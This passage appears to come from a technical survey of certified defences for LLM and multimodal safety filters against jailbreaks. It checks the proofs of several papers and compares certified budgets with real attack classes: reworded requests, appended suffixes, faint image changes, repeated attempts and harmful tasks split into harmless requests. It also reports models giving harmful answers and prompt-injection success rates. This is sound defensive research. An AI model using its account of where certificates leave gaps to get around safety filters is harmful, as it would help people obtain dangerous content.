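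### Checking a certificate by hand

Some other published radii look surprisingly large next to a radius of two tokens. In the February 2026 version of *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues report that their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, achieves a median certified radius of 8 tokens while keeping 70% of the tokens visible, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

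The method hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy, classifies what is left and takes a majority vote. Cheng and colleagues also train the model to cope with the missing tokens. Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n tokens, and each copy shows k of them. The chance that a copy shows none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

In those copies the attack has no effect. In all the others, which make up a share 1 − ρ, the attacker might reverse the vote. The winning label can therefore lose a share of up to 1 − ρ, and the other label can gain as much. The winner stays ahead if its original margin, the difference between the two shares, satisfies

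margin > 2(1 − ρ)

The paper's proof reaches this condition by a sound argument. If each copy shows 70% of the tokens, the chance that it leaves out a particular token is ρ = 0.3, so certifying a single edit would require a margin greater than 1.4. The margin cannot exceed 1, even when every copy votes the same way, so the proof certifies no edits with these settings.

The same calculation works for the other settings in the paper:

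| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The paper's theorem states a different condition from its proof, namely

margin > 1 − 2ρ

For one edit at 70%, this requires a margin of only 0.4, which is easy to reach. The algorithm also uses this version, which probably explains most of the large radii. But the printed condition is wrong. Suppose a filter labels every text harmful unless it contains one particular word. On a harmful request without that word, the filter labels every copy harmful, so the margin is 1 and the theorem certifies the request against one edit. But if the attacker replaces any token with that word, 70% of the copies will contain it, and the majority label will be "safe".

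Even the printed condition cannot produce the reported median. For eight edits, ρ is at most 0.3⁸, so the margin must exceed 0.999869. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, with which even a unanimous vote establishes a margin of only 0.999862, so the largest possible radius is 7. Elsewhere the paper gives an average radius of 14.6 for the same share of visible tokens, which is even further above this limit.

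The paper also claims a "deterministic certificate", but a certificate based on 100,000 random copies has a small chance of being wrong. It describes an attacker who can replace, insert or delete tokens, but the distance in its theorem counts only replacements. One passage mistakenly gives SmoothLLM's radius as its certified accuracy and its running time as its radius.

Chen and colleagues' radius would also be zero with a majority vote, which is a threshold of one half. They get a nonzero radius only by lowering the threshold for raising the alarm to 1 copy in 22,000. That result is good reason to be suspicious of a radius of 8 with a majority vote and most of the tokens visible.

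None of this affects the paper's measurements of actual attacks. With 70% of the tokens visible, the suffix attack's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Someone choosing a defence could reasonably consider that result, as they would the tests of Disrupt-and-Rectify, but they should give the certified radius no weight unless a corrected theorem supports it.

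## Certificates for text and images together

The caption "Look how many people love you" is friendly and a photograph of an empty desert is harmless, but together they make an insult. A safety filter that judged each separately would be right to pass both. To catch the insult, the filter has to judge the caption and the picture together, and a useful certificate has to cover that joint judgement.

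In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a filter against attackers who alter a few tokens of the text and slightly change the image. As far as they know, this is the first such certificate for text-image pairs that are harmful only in combination.

### Why two certificates do not add up

A filter's verdict on a text and picture can be certified against changes to the text alone and, separately, against changes to the picture alone. Even if both certificates are correct, an attacker who makes a permitted change to each input can still reverse the verdict.

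The formulas in Delattre and colleagues' appendix can be applied to a filter that judges many noisy copies of a text-image pair and decides by majority vote. Suppose each copy hides each word with probability 0.7 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the picture, and the filter flags 90% of the copies. From that figure alone, the defender can prove that the filter will still flag at least 60% after any one word changes, or at least 61% after the picture changes by an ℓ2 distance of 1. Both figures are above one half, so both certificates are valid.

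Now suppose the filter flags every copy in which a particular word is visible. When the noise hides that word, the filter relies on the picture and flags 86% of the copies. If the attacker replaces that word, the filter passes every copy in which the new word is visible.

| Attacker's change | Share of copies flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.86 = 90% |
| The word | 0.7 × 0.86 = 60% |
| The picture | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 67% |
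| Both | 0.7 × 0.53 = 37% |

Each certificate relies on alarms that a change to the other input removes. Similarly, the two proofs for WPA2 could not be combined because one depended on a condition that the other did not guarantee.

Delattre and colleagues' own counterexample is more abstract and contains a slip. It has two possible noisy texts, and the attack leaves the probability of one unchanged while making the other many times likelier. This is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1. The slip is easy to repair, because the argument requires only that the two texts have different ratios of new to old probability.

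### Noise in both inputs

Hybrid smoothing adds noise to both the text and the picture in each copy of the pair. In the part of the text that the attacker may alter, each token has probability β, usually 0.25, of being replaced with a random one. The picture receives Gaussian noise, which another model then partly removes. The filter labels each copy, and p is the share labelled unsafe.

The defender needs to know how far p can fall if the attacker changes d tokens and moves the picture a distance r. As in the knapsack bound for text, the worst filter that would produce p flags the noisy pairs with the lowest ratios:

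ratio = probability of this noisy pair after the attack / probability before it

The two kinds of noise are independent, so a pair's ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the picture's. The worst filter flags every pair whose ratio is below some cut-off t.

With text alone, many noisy texts have the same ratio, and the cut-off may fall in the middle of such a group. The picture noise removes these ties because its ratio can take any positive value. Exactly one cut-off then gives the observed share:

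p = Σ P(z)·Φ(r/2σ + (σ/r)·ln(t/γ(z)))

The sum runs over all noisy texts z. P(z) is the probability that z arises from the original text, γ(z) is the text's ratio, and Φ is the normal distribution function from the image certificates. After the attack, the worst filter would flag a share

V = Σ P′(z)·Φ(−r/2σ + (σ/r)·ln(t/γ(z)))

where P′(z) is the probability that z arises from the altered text. If only the picture changes, this gives the same result as Cohen and colleagues' formula.

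Certification then takes five steps:

1. Label 10,000 noisy copies and compute a lower bound on p with 99% confidence.
2. Choose a number of tokens d and group the noisy texts by their ratios. These depend only on d, so the defender need not try every possible suffix.
3. Choose a distance r and find the cut-off t numerically.
4. Calculate V, and accept r if V is above the filter's alarm threshold τ.
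5. Search for the largest acceptable r, then repeat for other values of d.

The result is a list that gives the largest permitted change to the picture for each number of tokens. The numerical search rounds in the safe direction. (One passage in the appendix prints the final condition the wrong way round, but the main theorem and its proof have it right.)

The calculation takes less than a second, but labelling the full list took about 500 seconds per pair on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 156 seconds for an image-only certificate. A shortcut took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

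### What the tests certified

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that takes a written safety policy and outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe". They removed the captions from pictures in the public Hateful Memes collection and kept them as separate text, then discarded every caption or picture that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe on its own. Of the remaining pairs, they kept the 400 that it classified as unsafe together.

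LLaVA-Guard therefore helped select its own test set. Without noise, it flags all 400 pairs by construction, so the results cannot show how many harmful pairs it misses.

The main averages cover only 100 of the pairs, those for which the text-only or the joint method certified something:

| Noise | Average image radius | Average number of suffix tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
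| Both | 3.76, with one suffix token allowed | 3.07 |

If the other 300 pairs count as zero, the average number of suffix tokens for the joint method falls from 3.07 to about 0.8.

Against an attacker who may add three tokens and change the picture by 0.5, the method certified 38% of the pairs with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. When the attacker may add five or more tokens, it certified almost none of them.

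If the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average budget is 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text noise alone. A budget is a whole number, so at most a third of these 100 pairs had a certificate against even one replaced token. Such low budgets are partly appropriate, because changing "love" to "hate" in the desert caption removes the insult, and a good filter should then change its verdict.

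More text noise increases the budget but leaves fewer pairs with a certificate:

| β | Pairs certified | Average number of tokens | Average image radius with that many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

In the last row the noise replaces every token in the suffix region, so the attacker's suffix has no effect, and eight is just the largest number tested. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/17, so the sample must have been 17 pairs or a multiple of 17, not the 100 pairs behind the main averages.

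Delattre and colleagues ran the method on MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 samples, without changing any settings. Just 7.5% of the samples were harmful only when the text and image were combined. For those, the average budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37, so the method seems to work beyond the memes. The theorem also applies to pairs in which the text or the image is harmful by itself, but the paper gives no averages for them.

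### An alarm threshold of 1 in 22,000

All these figures depend on the threshold τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The system labels a pair unsafe if the filter flags more than about 1 in 22,000 of its noisy copies.

For changes to the picture alone, the radius is

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

With a majority vote, τ is one half and the second term is zero. With τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91, which adds 3.91σ to the radius. The average image-only radius was 3.99. The paper does not state σ for that table, but σ = 0.5 allows a radius of at most 3.61, so σ was apparently 1.0. If so, almost all of the average radius comes from the threshold, and a pair that the filter flags in only 1% of noisy copies would still get a radius of about 1.6.

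With σ = 1.0, a majority vote over 10,000 copies could certify an image radius of at most 3.31, even if every copy voted the same way. With β = 0.25, it would certify no changes to the text, because replacing a single token could reduce the share of alarms to about 25%.

A certificate therefore needs little evidence. At least 4 of 10,000 noisy copies must come back "unsafe". With 4, the lower bound on p is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the threshold, so the system can certify the verdict "unsafe" for the unaltered pair even though the other 9,996 copies came back "safe".

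Delattre and colleagues call the threshold very conservative, which is true in the sense that the system raises the alarm on the slightest evidence. But they also argue in an appendix that it requires a filter that is highly confident about the original pair, and the calculation above shows the opposite. Their main text correctly states that smaller thresholds "tolerate weaker confidence".

A low threshold makes the system more likely to flag harmless pairs. If the filter wrongly flags 1 noisy copy in 10,000 and the system tests 10,000 copies of each pair, about 63% of harmless pairs will have at least one false alarm, which is enough to exceed the threshold. The appendices do not report how often the system flags harmless pairs, and their accuracy table covers only pairs that the filter had already flagged without noise. Delattre and colleagues checked that picture noise alone does not cause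 alarms, but they give no rate.

The threshold comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested harmless text requests. If a filter raises no alarm in 100,000 noisy copies of a request, its true alarm rate for that request is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, with 99% confidence. Chen and colleagues used a different filter, which judged only text. These papers don't show whether the threshold suits LLaVA-Guard.

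As with Chen and colleagues' text filter, the low threshold also means a deployed system has to check many copies of every input. For a pair at the edge of the certificate, checking 10,000 copies might give only a 37% chance of any alarm.

Delattre and colleagues also tested 20 of the pairs against an attack designed for the smoothed filter. With changes at the certified limit, the filter labelled about 74% of the noisy copies "safe" on average. This assumes that the figure is the share of votes, since their description is slightly inconsistent. The result does not contradict the certificate, which only rules out a share above 99.995%, but a majority vote would have passed a typical attacked pair. Tripling the image radius raised the share only to 77%, while four extra tokens raised it to 90%, so the filter seems more vulnerable to changes in the text. The test estimated each share from 1,000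 copies, too few to reliably detect a share above 99.995%.

### Finding where the suffix begins

The suffix results assume that the noise affects only the attacker's suffix and the padding around it, not the original caption. This is easy to arrange during certification because the defender has the original caption. In deployment, the defender does not know where the suffix begins. If the filter put the noise after the last token it received, the attacker's suffix would stay intact and the theorem would not apply.

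An appendix handles texts of different lengths by treating each one as if it were padded to a fixed length with blank tokens, so that a suffix replaces some of the blanks. This makes the mathematics work, but it gives the filter no way to identify which tokens replaced blanks.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by also adding noise to much of the request. Delattre and colleagues' accuracy table suggests that a similar approach here would make the system recognise far fewer harmful pairs. With β = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, the system recognised 91% of them when the noise was confined to the suffix, but only 33% when the noise covered the whole text.

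The result for replacements anywhere in the text needs no boundary, so 0.33 tokens is a more realistic figure for a filter that sees only the finished message. Delattre and colleagues write that this setting also covers insertions, but their texts have a fixed length, so one insertion can count as many replacements, as it does in the knapsack bound.

### Counting changed elements

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, assumes that the attacker can change only a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, video frames or single sound samples, but can change those in any way. Instead of adding noise, the system repeatedly picks a small random selection of elements from each input, classifies the selection and takes a vote.

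Suppose the attacker changes r₁ of n₁ elements in one input and r₂ of n₂ in the other, and each selection contains k₁ and k₂ elements. As in Certified Semantic Smoothing, the proof depends on the chance ρ that a selection misses every changed element. With two inputs, this is

ρ = [C(n₁ − r₁, k₁) / C(n₁, k₁)] × [C(n₂ − r₂, k₂) / C(n₂, k₂)]

The winning label is again safe if its lead over the runner-up is at least 2(1 − ρ). The multiplication makes this a joint certificate, because a selection is unaffected only if it includes none of the changes to either input.

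Wang and colleagues tested the method on recognising emotions in videos with sound. Each video had 108 frames and 79,380 sound samples, and each selection kept 5 frames and 1,000 sound samples. If the attacker changes eight frames and eight sound samples, ρ is 0.61 and the winner needs a lead of 0.78. The method certified more than 40% of the test videos at this level, while an older method for single inputs, applied to both together, certified none.

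Certified accuracy was zero at ten changes of each kind. The winner would need a lead of 0.93, and the 100 selections used in the tests are too few to establish that lead even if the vote is unanimous. More selections would therefore extend the certificate somewhat, without any change to the model.

The certificate still holds if an attacker entirely replaces eight of a recording's 79,380 sound samples, or about 0.01%, but it gives no protection against faint noise throughout the recording. Hybrid smoothing, by contrast, protects pictures against faint changes across the whole image.

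The other test, finding the road in paired colour and depth images, did not involve text either. Delattre and colleagues tried the same kind of selection on 100 memes. When each selection kept half of the text and half of the picture, the average share of "unsafe" votes fell from 100% to 12%, and it fell further with smaller selections. These memes depend on a few words and one detail of the picture, and a random selection often leaves out one or the other.

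They report that none of the 100 memes stayed above the threshold. That threshold cannot be τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, because the average could not be 12% if every meme were below 0.0046%. Their conclusion still looks right for a typical meme. If half the elements are visible, any single changed element appears in half the copies, so a certificate would need a share above 50% even with the lowest threshold.

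### Certifying the features or the answer

Researchers can certify other things besides a filter's verdict. A multimodal model's encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, which a language model uses to write an answer. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify a limit on how much a small change to the picture can change the features.

Their system averages the features of many noisy copies. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean picture, and let S = (1 + s)/2. For a change to the picture of length ε, the similarity is then at least

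2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Xia and colleagues define their certified radius as the largest change for which this bound is at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. They also trained an extra module that removes noise before the encoder and adjusts the features afterwards. These are the average radii for σ = 0.5 on 2,500 photographs:

| Encoder | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
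| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 |

For tasks that depend directly on the features, the guarantee also applies to the result. In image classification, the average certified radius with CLIP was 0.82, about the same as for ordinary randomized smoothing. The radius was much smaller for matching a photograph to the right caption among many, because several captions often fit almost equally well.

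But the certificate does not directly cover the generated answer. Nobody has proved that a language model gives a harmless answer whenever the features are within 60 degrees of the originals. Xia and colleagues consider certifying the full model too difficult and computationally demanding, and only test it. The guarantee also covers changes to the picture but not the text, so it cannot rule out a harmful combination of the two.

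In tests, three attacks tried to make the model LLaVA-1.5 describe a picture as something the attacker had chosen. The defence cut their success rates from 88–94% to 3–6%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at 92%. The attacks could change every colour value by up to 16/255, which for a 224 × 224 pixel picture can amount to an ℓ2 length of about 24. This is far outside any certified radius here, so the result is evidence for the defence but not for the certificate. The attacks also aimed for wrong descriptions rather than harmful answers.

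In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to certifying the answer. Randomized smoothing needs a small set of labels to vote on, but a model can word the same reply in countless ways, so they use a second classifier, called an oracle, to label each answer harmful or harmless, and certify that label. They also show that a system can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies than usual with little loss, which matters when every copy requires a full answer from a large model.

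The theorem requires a limit on the oracle's error rate that holds for the answers an attacker can provoke. An oracle tested on ordinary answers might do worse on those. According to Delattre and colleagues, the method also treats the model essentially as an image model, so it does not certify separate budgets for tokens and pictures. For text models, Chen and colleagues describe the same idea of judging the answer, but they expected it to be difficult in practice and certified a filter instead.

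### Sound and video

MMCert covers video with sound, but for emotion recognition rather than jailbreaks. For sound alone, *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) warns that a certified radius does not fully describe the guarantee. A system may add noise to the recorded sound wave or to features computed from it, and the two certificates cover different changes. Volume also matters, because a change of a given size is a much larger part of a quiet recording than of a loud one. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state where they added the noise, how they handled the volume and how large the radius is relative to the signal. Its certificates apply to classifying sounds, so they do not cover what a voice assistant says in reply.

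Researchers have also begun to apply smoothing to spoken conversation, as in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026). Attacks that use sound or video have also been studied less than attacks that use images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) analysed 65 works in detail, of which 58 involved images or video, 9 involved audio and 4 dealt specifically with video. There are therefore fewer measured attacks to help set a realistic budget for changes to sound or video.

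## How much of real jailbreak practice the certificates cover

A certificate for a safety filter covers small changes to one harmful input that the filter already flags. Many jailbreaks do not begin with such an input. An attacker can word a request from scratch, upload any picture, try a hundred times or spread a task over a long conversation.

The table compares nine general classes of jailbreak with published certificates. For conversations, *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3LLM, which bounds an average risk rather than trying to rule out every attack.

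| Class of jailbreak | Does a certificate cover it? | Budget | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text | Yes, if the filter flags the original request | Erase-and-check: any length the defender chooses, such as 20 tokens | Llama 2 and DistilBERT as filters |
| Small image noise | Yes, if the filter flags the original input | Delattre and colleagues: average ℓ2 radius of 3.76, with one appended token | LLaVA-Guard |
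| Rewording or role play | Only if it replaces a few tokens | Chen and colleagues: 2.02 tokens on average | GPT-4o as a filter |
| Writing placed inside an image | Only if the changed pixels stay within the image radius | The same 3.76 | LLaVA-Guard, on pictures without writing |
| Freely chosen image | No, because a radius needs an original image | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Audio | For recognising emotions, which is a different task | MMCert: eight sound samples and eight video frames | An emotion classifier |
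| Long conversations | Average risk only | C3LLM: a 95% interval for a stated distribution of conversations | Six models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Many repeated attempts | Yes for erase-and-check, only partly for defences that use random noise | The same budget on every attempt | As for appended text |
| Harmful task split into harmless requests | Not by certifying each verdict | Not applicable | Not applicable |

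Averaging the rows would mislead, because the attacker chooses which class of attack to use. A perfect certificate for appended text gives no guarantee against someone who rewords the request.

### Requests with new wording

Suppose a filter flags a 12-token request and is certified to keep flagging it if up to two tokens are replaced. Someone who rewords the request may replace all 12 tokens and add more. The certificate gives no information about whether the filter would flag the reworded request, which would need its own certificate.

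A new certificate around the reworded request would not help. If the filter flags the request, the defender has already caught it. If the filter passes it, the certificate applies to a wrong verdict, as with Ghiasi and colleagues' altered photographs.

Current models also seem weakest against rewording. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An AI attacker without safety training wrote the jailbreaks and saw only the text of the target's replies. Five AI judges from different companies then assessed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

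| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording that adapts to the model's replies, broad search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewording that adapts to the model's replies, simpler search | 7.66% | 4.70%, from a partial run | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises of the text | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

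The three kinds of rewording produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5. Rewriting a whole request normally changes far more than two tokens, so certificates of the current size would have covered few of these attacks, if any. But Franco's tests did not include pictures or automatically optimised suffixes, so they can't show how often attacks within a certified budget would succeed on these models.

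The exact rates depend on the judges. The strictest judge labelled 20% of the candidate answers harmful, while the other four labelled 58% to 67% harmful. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model than the other two, which may explain part of its higher rate. But the same judges assessed all three models, and the difference between reworded requests and fixed disguises is too large for the choice of judges or the newer attacker to explain.

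### Pictures without an original

In the standard test of an image classifier, the attacker receives a photograph with a known label and alters it. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot can choose or create the whole image, so there is no original to measure a distance from, and a limit on the distance means nothing. As with rewording, certifying the verdict on the uploaded picture doesn't show that the verdict is right.

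Writing inside a picture is a borderline case, because an attacker may add it to an existing image. Turning one white pixel black changes three colour values from 1 to 0, an ℓ2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. A radius of 3.76 therefore covers this change in only four pixels, too few for a readable word. It would also cover very faint writing, such as letters that occupy 1,000 pixels and change each colour value by no more than about 17 of 255 steps.

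A text certificate does not cover words written in a picture either, because it counts only the tokens in the written message. Delattre and colleagues' main test could not measure this kind of attack because they had removed the writing from the pictures and supplied it as a separate caption.

The mismatch partly comes from how researchers define an attack. In the formal definition that Jain and colleagues give in their survey, the attacker adds a change δᵢ to each input i, subject to

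‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ εᵢ

where εᵢ is a small budget. They keep this limit even in their formula for jailbreaks, although a chatbot user who is the attacker has no need to hide the change.

Models differ considerably in how safely they respond to tests that combine text and images. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models that were current in January 2026. According to its project page, GPT-5.2 gave safe responses in 97.24% of the tests with text-and-image attacks, while the rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one of the benchmarks. Failures were frequent in long dialogues and when role play or complicated formatting obscured the harmful purpose, and none of these attacks is a small change to a known input.

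There is less evidence for audio. An attacker can reword a spoken request or record a new one, so a budget for altered sound samples would have the same limitations as one for pixels.

### Certified and tested image budgets

Even for small image noise, the certified budgets are smaller than the ones researchers commonly use to test models. A typical test lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the longest permitted change is

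(8/255)·√150,528 ≈ 12.2

in the ℓ2 norm. The next table converts the certified radii to the same terms. The last column shows how much every colour value could change at once without leaving the certified region.

| Budget | ℓ2 length | Equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| Common test | 12.2 | 8/255 |
| Delattre and colleagues, average with one appended token | 3.76 | 2.5/255 |
| Cohen and colleagues, radius reached for 12% of ImageNet images | 3.0 | 2.0/255 |
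| Xia and colleagues, best average for a picture's features | 0.51 | 0.3/255 |

The comparison assumes that all these radii use the 0-to-1 scale and pictures of this size. If the pictures were larger or the scale were wider, such as −1 to 1, the test change would be longer and the gap would be wider for the same radius.

A radius of 3.76 covers a change of 8/255 to up to about 14,000 colour values, or 9.5% of the picture, but not to the whole image. It also covers some changes that the test forbids, such as a large change to a single value. Most of the radius comes from the rule that 1 alarm in 22,000 noisy copies is enough.

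More noise would extend the radius, but probably not far enough. With a majority vote over 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Reaching 12.2 would therefore take a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white, and few pictures would stay recognisable. Delattre and colleagues' low alarm threshold, with 10,000 copies, would still require a σ of about 1.7, even if the filter flagged every copy.

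### Repeated attempts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each independent try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For q = 1% and k = 100, this is about 63%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) uses the same formula to criticise tests that check only a model's most likely answer. These tests missed most of the risk in the more heavily safety-trained models, because those models rarely failed on their most likely answer but sometimes failed on others.

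Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose an attack always works for 1 request in 100 and never works for the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, and repeating it 100 times would still succeed for only 1% of requests. The formula is right when every request has the same chance of success, and otherwise it overstates the average success rate. But attackers can also learn from refusals, as in Franco's tests, which raises their chances on later tries.

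Developers have started to report results from tests that allow repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which attackers adapt over several messages, and the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. It also reports results for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

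In a different prompt injection test, OpenAI reports that the defence succeeds on 99.79% of queries. If each attack independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. A rate per attempt can therefore make the same model look much safer than a rate over many attempts.

If the filter in erase-and-check always returns the same result for the same text, repeating an attack doesn't help, because a suffix within the budget will fail every time.

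Defences that add random noise are less reliable in this respect, because a running system checks only a limited number of noisy copies. At the edge of Chen and colleagues' certificate, a system that checks 100,000 copies still has a 1% chance of raising no alarm. If the system draws fresh noise each time, the tries are independent, so an attacker who submits the same text 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it through at least once.

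This is a limit on how the system runs, and the certificate is still correct. A provider could also suspend an account after the first alarm. If the system checked 100,000 copies, that would stop most attackers long before the hundredth try. But this protection comes from account monitoring, and an attacker with many accounts could weaken it.

### Average risk in conversations

Wang and colleagues approach long conversations differently. They argue that for any language model it is possible to find some conversation that leads to a catastrophic answer, such as instructions for a biological weapon. A certificate that no such conversation exists would therefore be false for every model, and could not help anyone compare them. C3LLM instead estimates how often conversations of a specified kind lead to such an answer. It works as follows:

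1. Choose a harmful goal and collect 100 less harmful questions related to it.
2. Link questions that are similar in meaning but not nearly identical.
3. Define a probability distribution over sequences of these questions.
4. Draw 50 sequences at random, put the questions to the model and let a judge model decide whether any answer reveals the harmful information.
5. From the number of harmful conversations, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true probability.

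Wang and colleagues used four distributions. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak text. Two follow the links between related questions, and one of these requires the last question to be close to the harmful goal. The fourth reacts to the model's refusals.

They tested six models on 28 chemical and biological goals and 40 cybercrime goals. The table gives the highest of the four results for each model. Each interval is a median over all the goals in that group.

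| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 1.3–16.5% | 0.1–10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.1–33.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% |

These intervals are much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A lower bound of 72% means that ordinary sampling, with no search for the best attack, led DeepSeek-R1 to harmful answers in most conversations about a typical cybercrime goal, and a cleverer attacker could not make that result less serious.

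The upper bounds are less informative. If none of the 50 conversations is harmful, the interval still extends to 7.1%. An upper bound below 1% would take 368 conversations with no harmful answers.

Even a very low upper bound would not rule out an attack. For example, 100 questions can form about 9 billion different sequences of five. If all were equally likely and 1% led to a harmful answer, there would be about 90 million harmful conversations, and an attacker needs to find only one. The bound also doesn't apply to questions outside the chosen 100, or to an attacker who picks sequences in another way. Security definitions in cryptography avoid this problem by covering every efficient attacker.

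Treating the interval as a measure of actual harm also assumes that GPT-4o, the judge in these tests, is accurate. If it misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones, the interval describes only its verdicts.

C3LLM still has an advantage over a fixed list of test questions. Wang and colleagues compared its lower bounds for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime with the share of harmful answers when they asked each question separately. The lower bound was more than five percentage points higher in 157 of 160 combinations of goal and distribution, but in only 22 when they compared it with fixed conversations of five questions. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from testing whole conversations rather than from random sampling.

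*C-SafeGen* gives another statistical guarantee. The system checks each claim while a language model is writing an answer, and goes back to revise claims that appear unsafe. The paper derives an upper bound on the remaining risk that holds with high probability, using conformal analysis, which normally assumes that future inputs resemble the data used to set it up. An attacker has every reason to send something different, so such a bound is more convincing as a guarantee about ordinary use than about determined attacks.

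### Harmless requests with a harmful total

A certificate for one verdict does not limit the harm that several answers can do together. If a harmful task has five steps that each look harmless alone, a filter that judges the requests separately may be right to pass all five. Certifying those verdicts would not help, because none of them is wrong.

The caption and the desert photograph raised the same difficulty, and Delattre and colleagues dealt with it by certifying a single verdict on the two together. In principle, a defender could also certify a verdict on a whole series of requests. But the filter would first have to detect their combined purpose, and an attacker could spread the requests over different days, accounts or companies.

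OpenAI already tests for part of this problem. The Astra system card describes difficult conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the harmful intent. OpenAI also tests the model together with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and separately reports improving how Astra's safeguards handle information across conversations. These measures address a class of attack that per-message certificates leave out, but the evidence for them comes from tests rather than proofs.

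### Results on deployed models

Even without certificates, developers have made models more resistant to jailbreaks. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models generated these fixed tests to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score low. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, to check whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

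These jailbreak tests used the main model without the classifiers that protect the product, so the complete system should be harder to break than the scores suggest. A certified filter would fit alongside those classifiers, because a developer could add it without changing the main model.

Newer models are not always more resistant. Across the two types of attack that Franco used on all three Anthropic models, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's own tests, the related Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

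Anthropic also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, although Franco counted 1,282 harmful answers from it. Both can be true, because a jailbreak can produce harmful answers without being critically severe. In a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic rates severity by how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find.

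None of these is a distance between inputs. A certificate treats all two-token changes alike, whether they would unlock a mild insult or a serious cyberattack. A developer who cares most about rare, severe harm therefore needs to know which harmful requests the filter can certify, as well as the average radius.

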